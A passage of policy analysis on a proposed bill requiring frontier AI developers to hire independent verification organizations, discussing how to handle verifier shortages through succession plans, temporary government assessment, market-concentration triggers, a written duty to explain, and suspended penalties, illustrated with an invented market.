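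Each IVO would plan for its own failure, much as large banks do. It would name a possible successor for each client, explain how it would hand over its tests and promise to keep key staff for a few weeks. The bill helps a little, because it requires the developer as well as the IVO to keep each unredacted report and its supporting material. A successor could start from the developer's copy even if the old IVO had closed.

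Government staff would need a new law to assess developers themselves. Under the bill, the Under Secretary can order a developer to obtain an extra assessment or tell an IVO to prepare one, but government staff can't replace the IVO. Congress could let them do so temporarily when a developer has no IVO to hire, and require the government to return the work once a suitable IVO became available.

The Under Secretary could also make a shortage disappear from the figures by raising the spending threshold so that fewer developers needed an IVO. In the invented market, if developers 1 and 2 no longer needed one, the capacity ratio would rise from 1.8 to 4.5 even if no one hired more assessors. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so a lack of verifiers would be a bad reason to change them.

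In such a small market, the numbers are too unstable for the law to set fixed triggers, so that a certain HHI or waiting time automatically leads to one of these responses. If developer 5 moved from Cedar to Birch, that one contract would raise the HHI in the example from 4,600 to 5,200. Automatic triggers would, however, be hard to ignore, while the official reviews of company auditors and rating agencies have described the same problems for years with few consequences.

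A trigger or deadline can also discourage good behaviour or encourage evasion. If the government investigated every IVO that reversed more than 20 per cent of its reports, Alder would have a reason to keep quiet when a client's model changed. An agency with a 180-day limit on licence decisions could meet it by declaring applications incomplete and restarting the 180 days.

A high score also would not show which remedy would work. In 2008, GAO recommended no remedy for company auditing, but a rule requiring action at a fixed score would have forced Congress or the regulator to choose one anyway.

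A duty to explain would avoid most of these problems. Congress could require the Under Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days whenever GAO found that a developer had fewer than two suitable verifiers, or would have none if one verifier closed. The Under Secretary could propose a remedy or argue that none was worth its cost, and GAO would check what had happened since when it prepared its next report.

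An automatic response makes sense only when a developer loses its IVO through no fault of its own and every other IVO confirms that it has no room for another client. The developer would otherwise face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO when none was available. Congress could suspend those penalties for 90 days, as long as the developer kept looking and gave the Under Secretary the information an IVO would have received.
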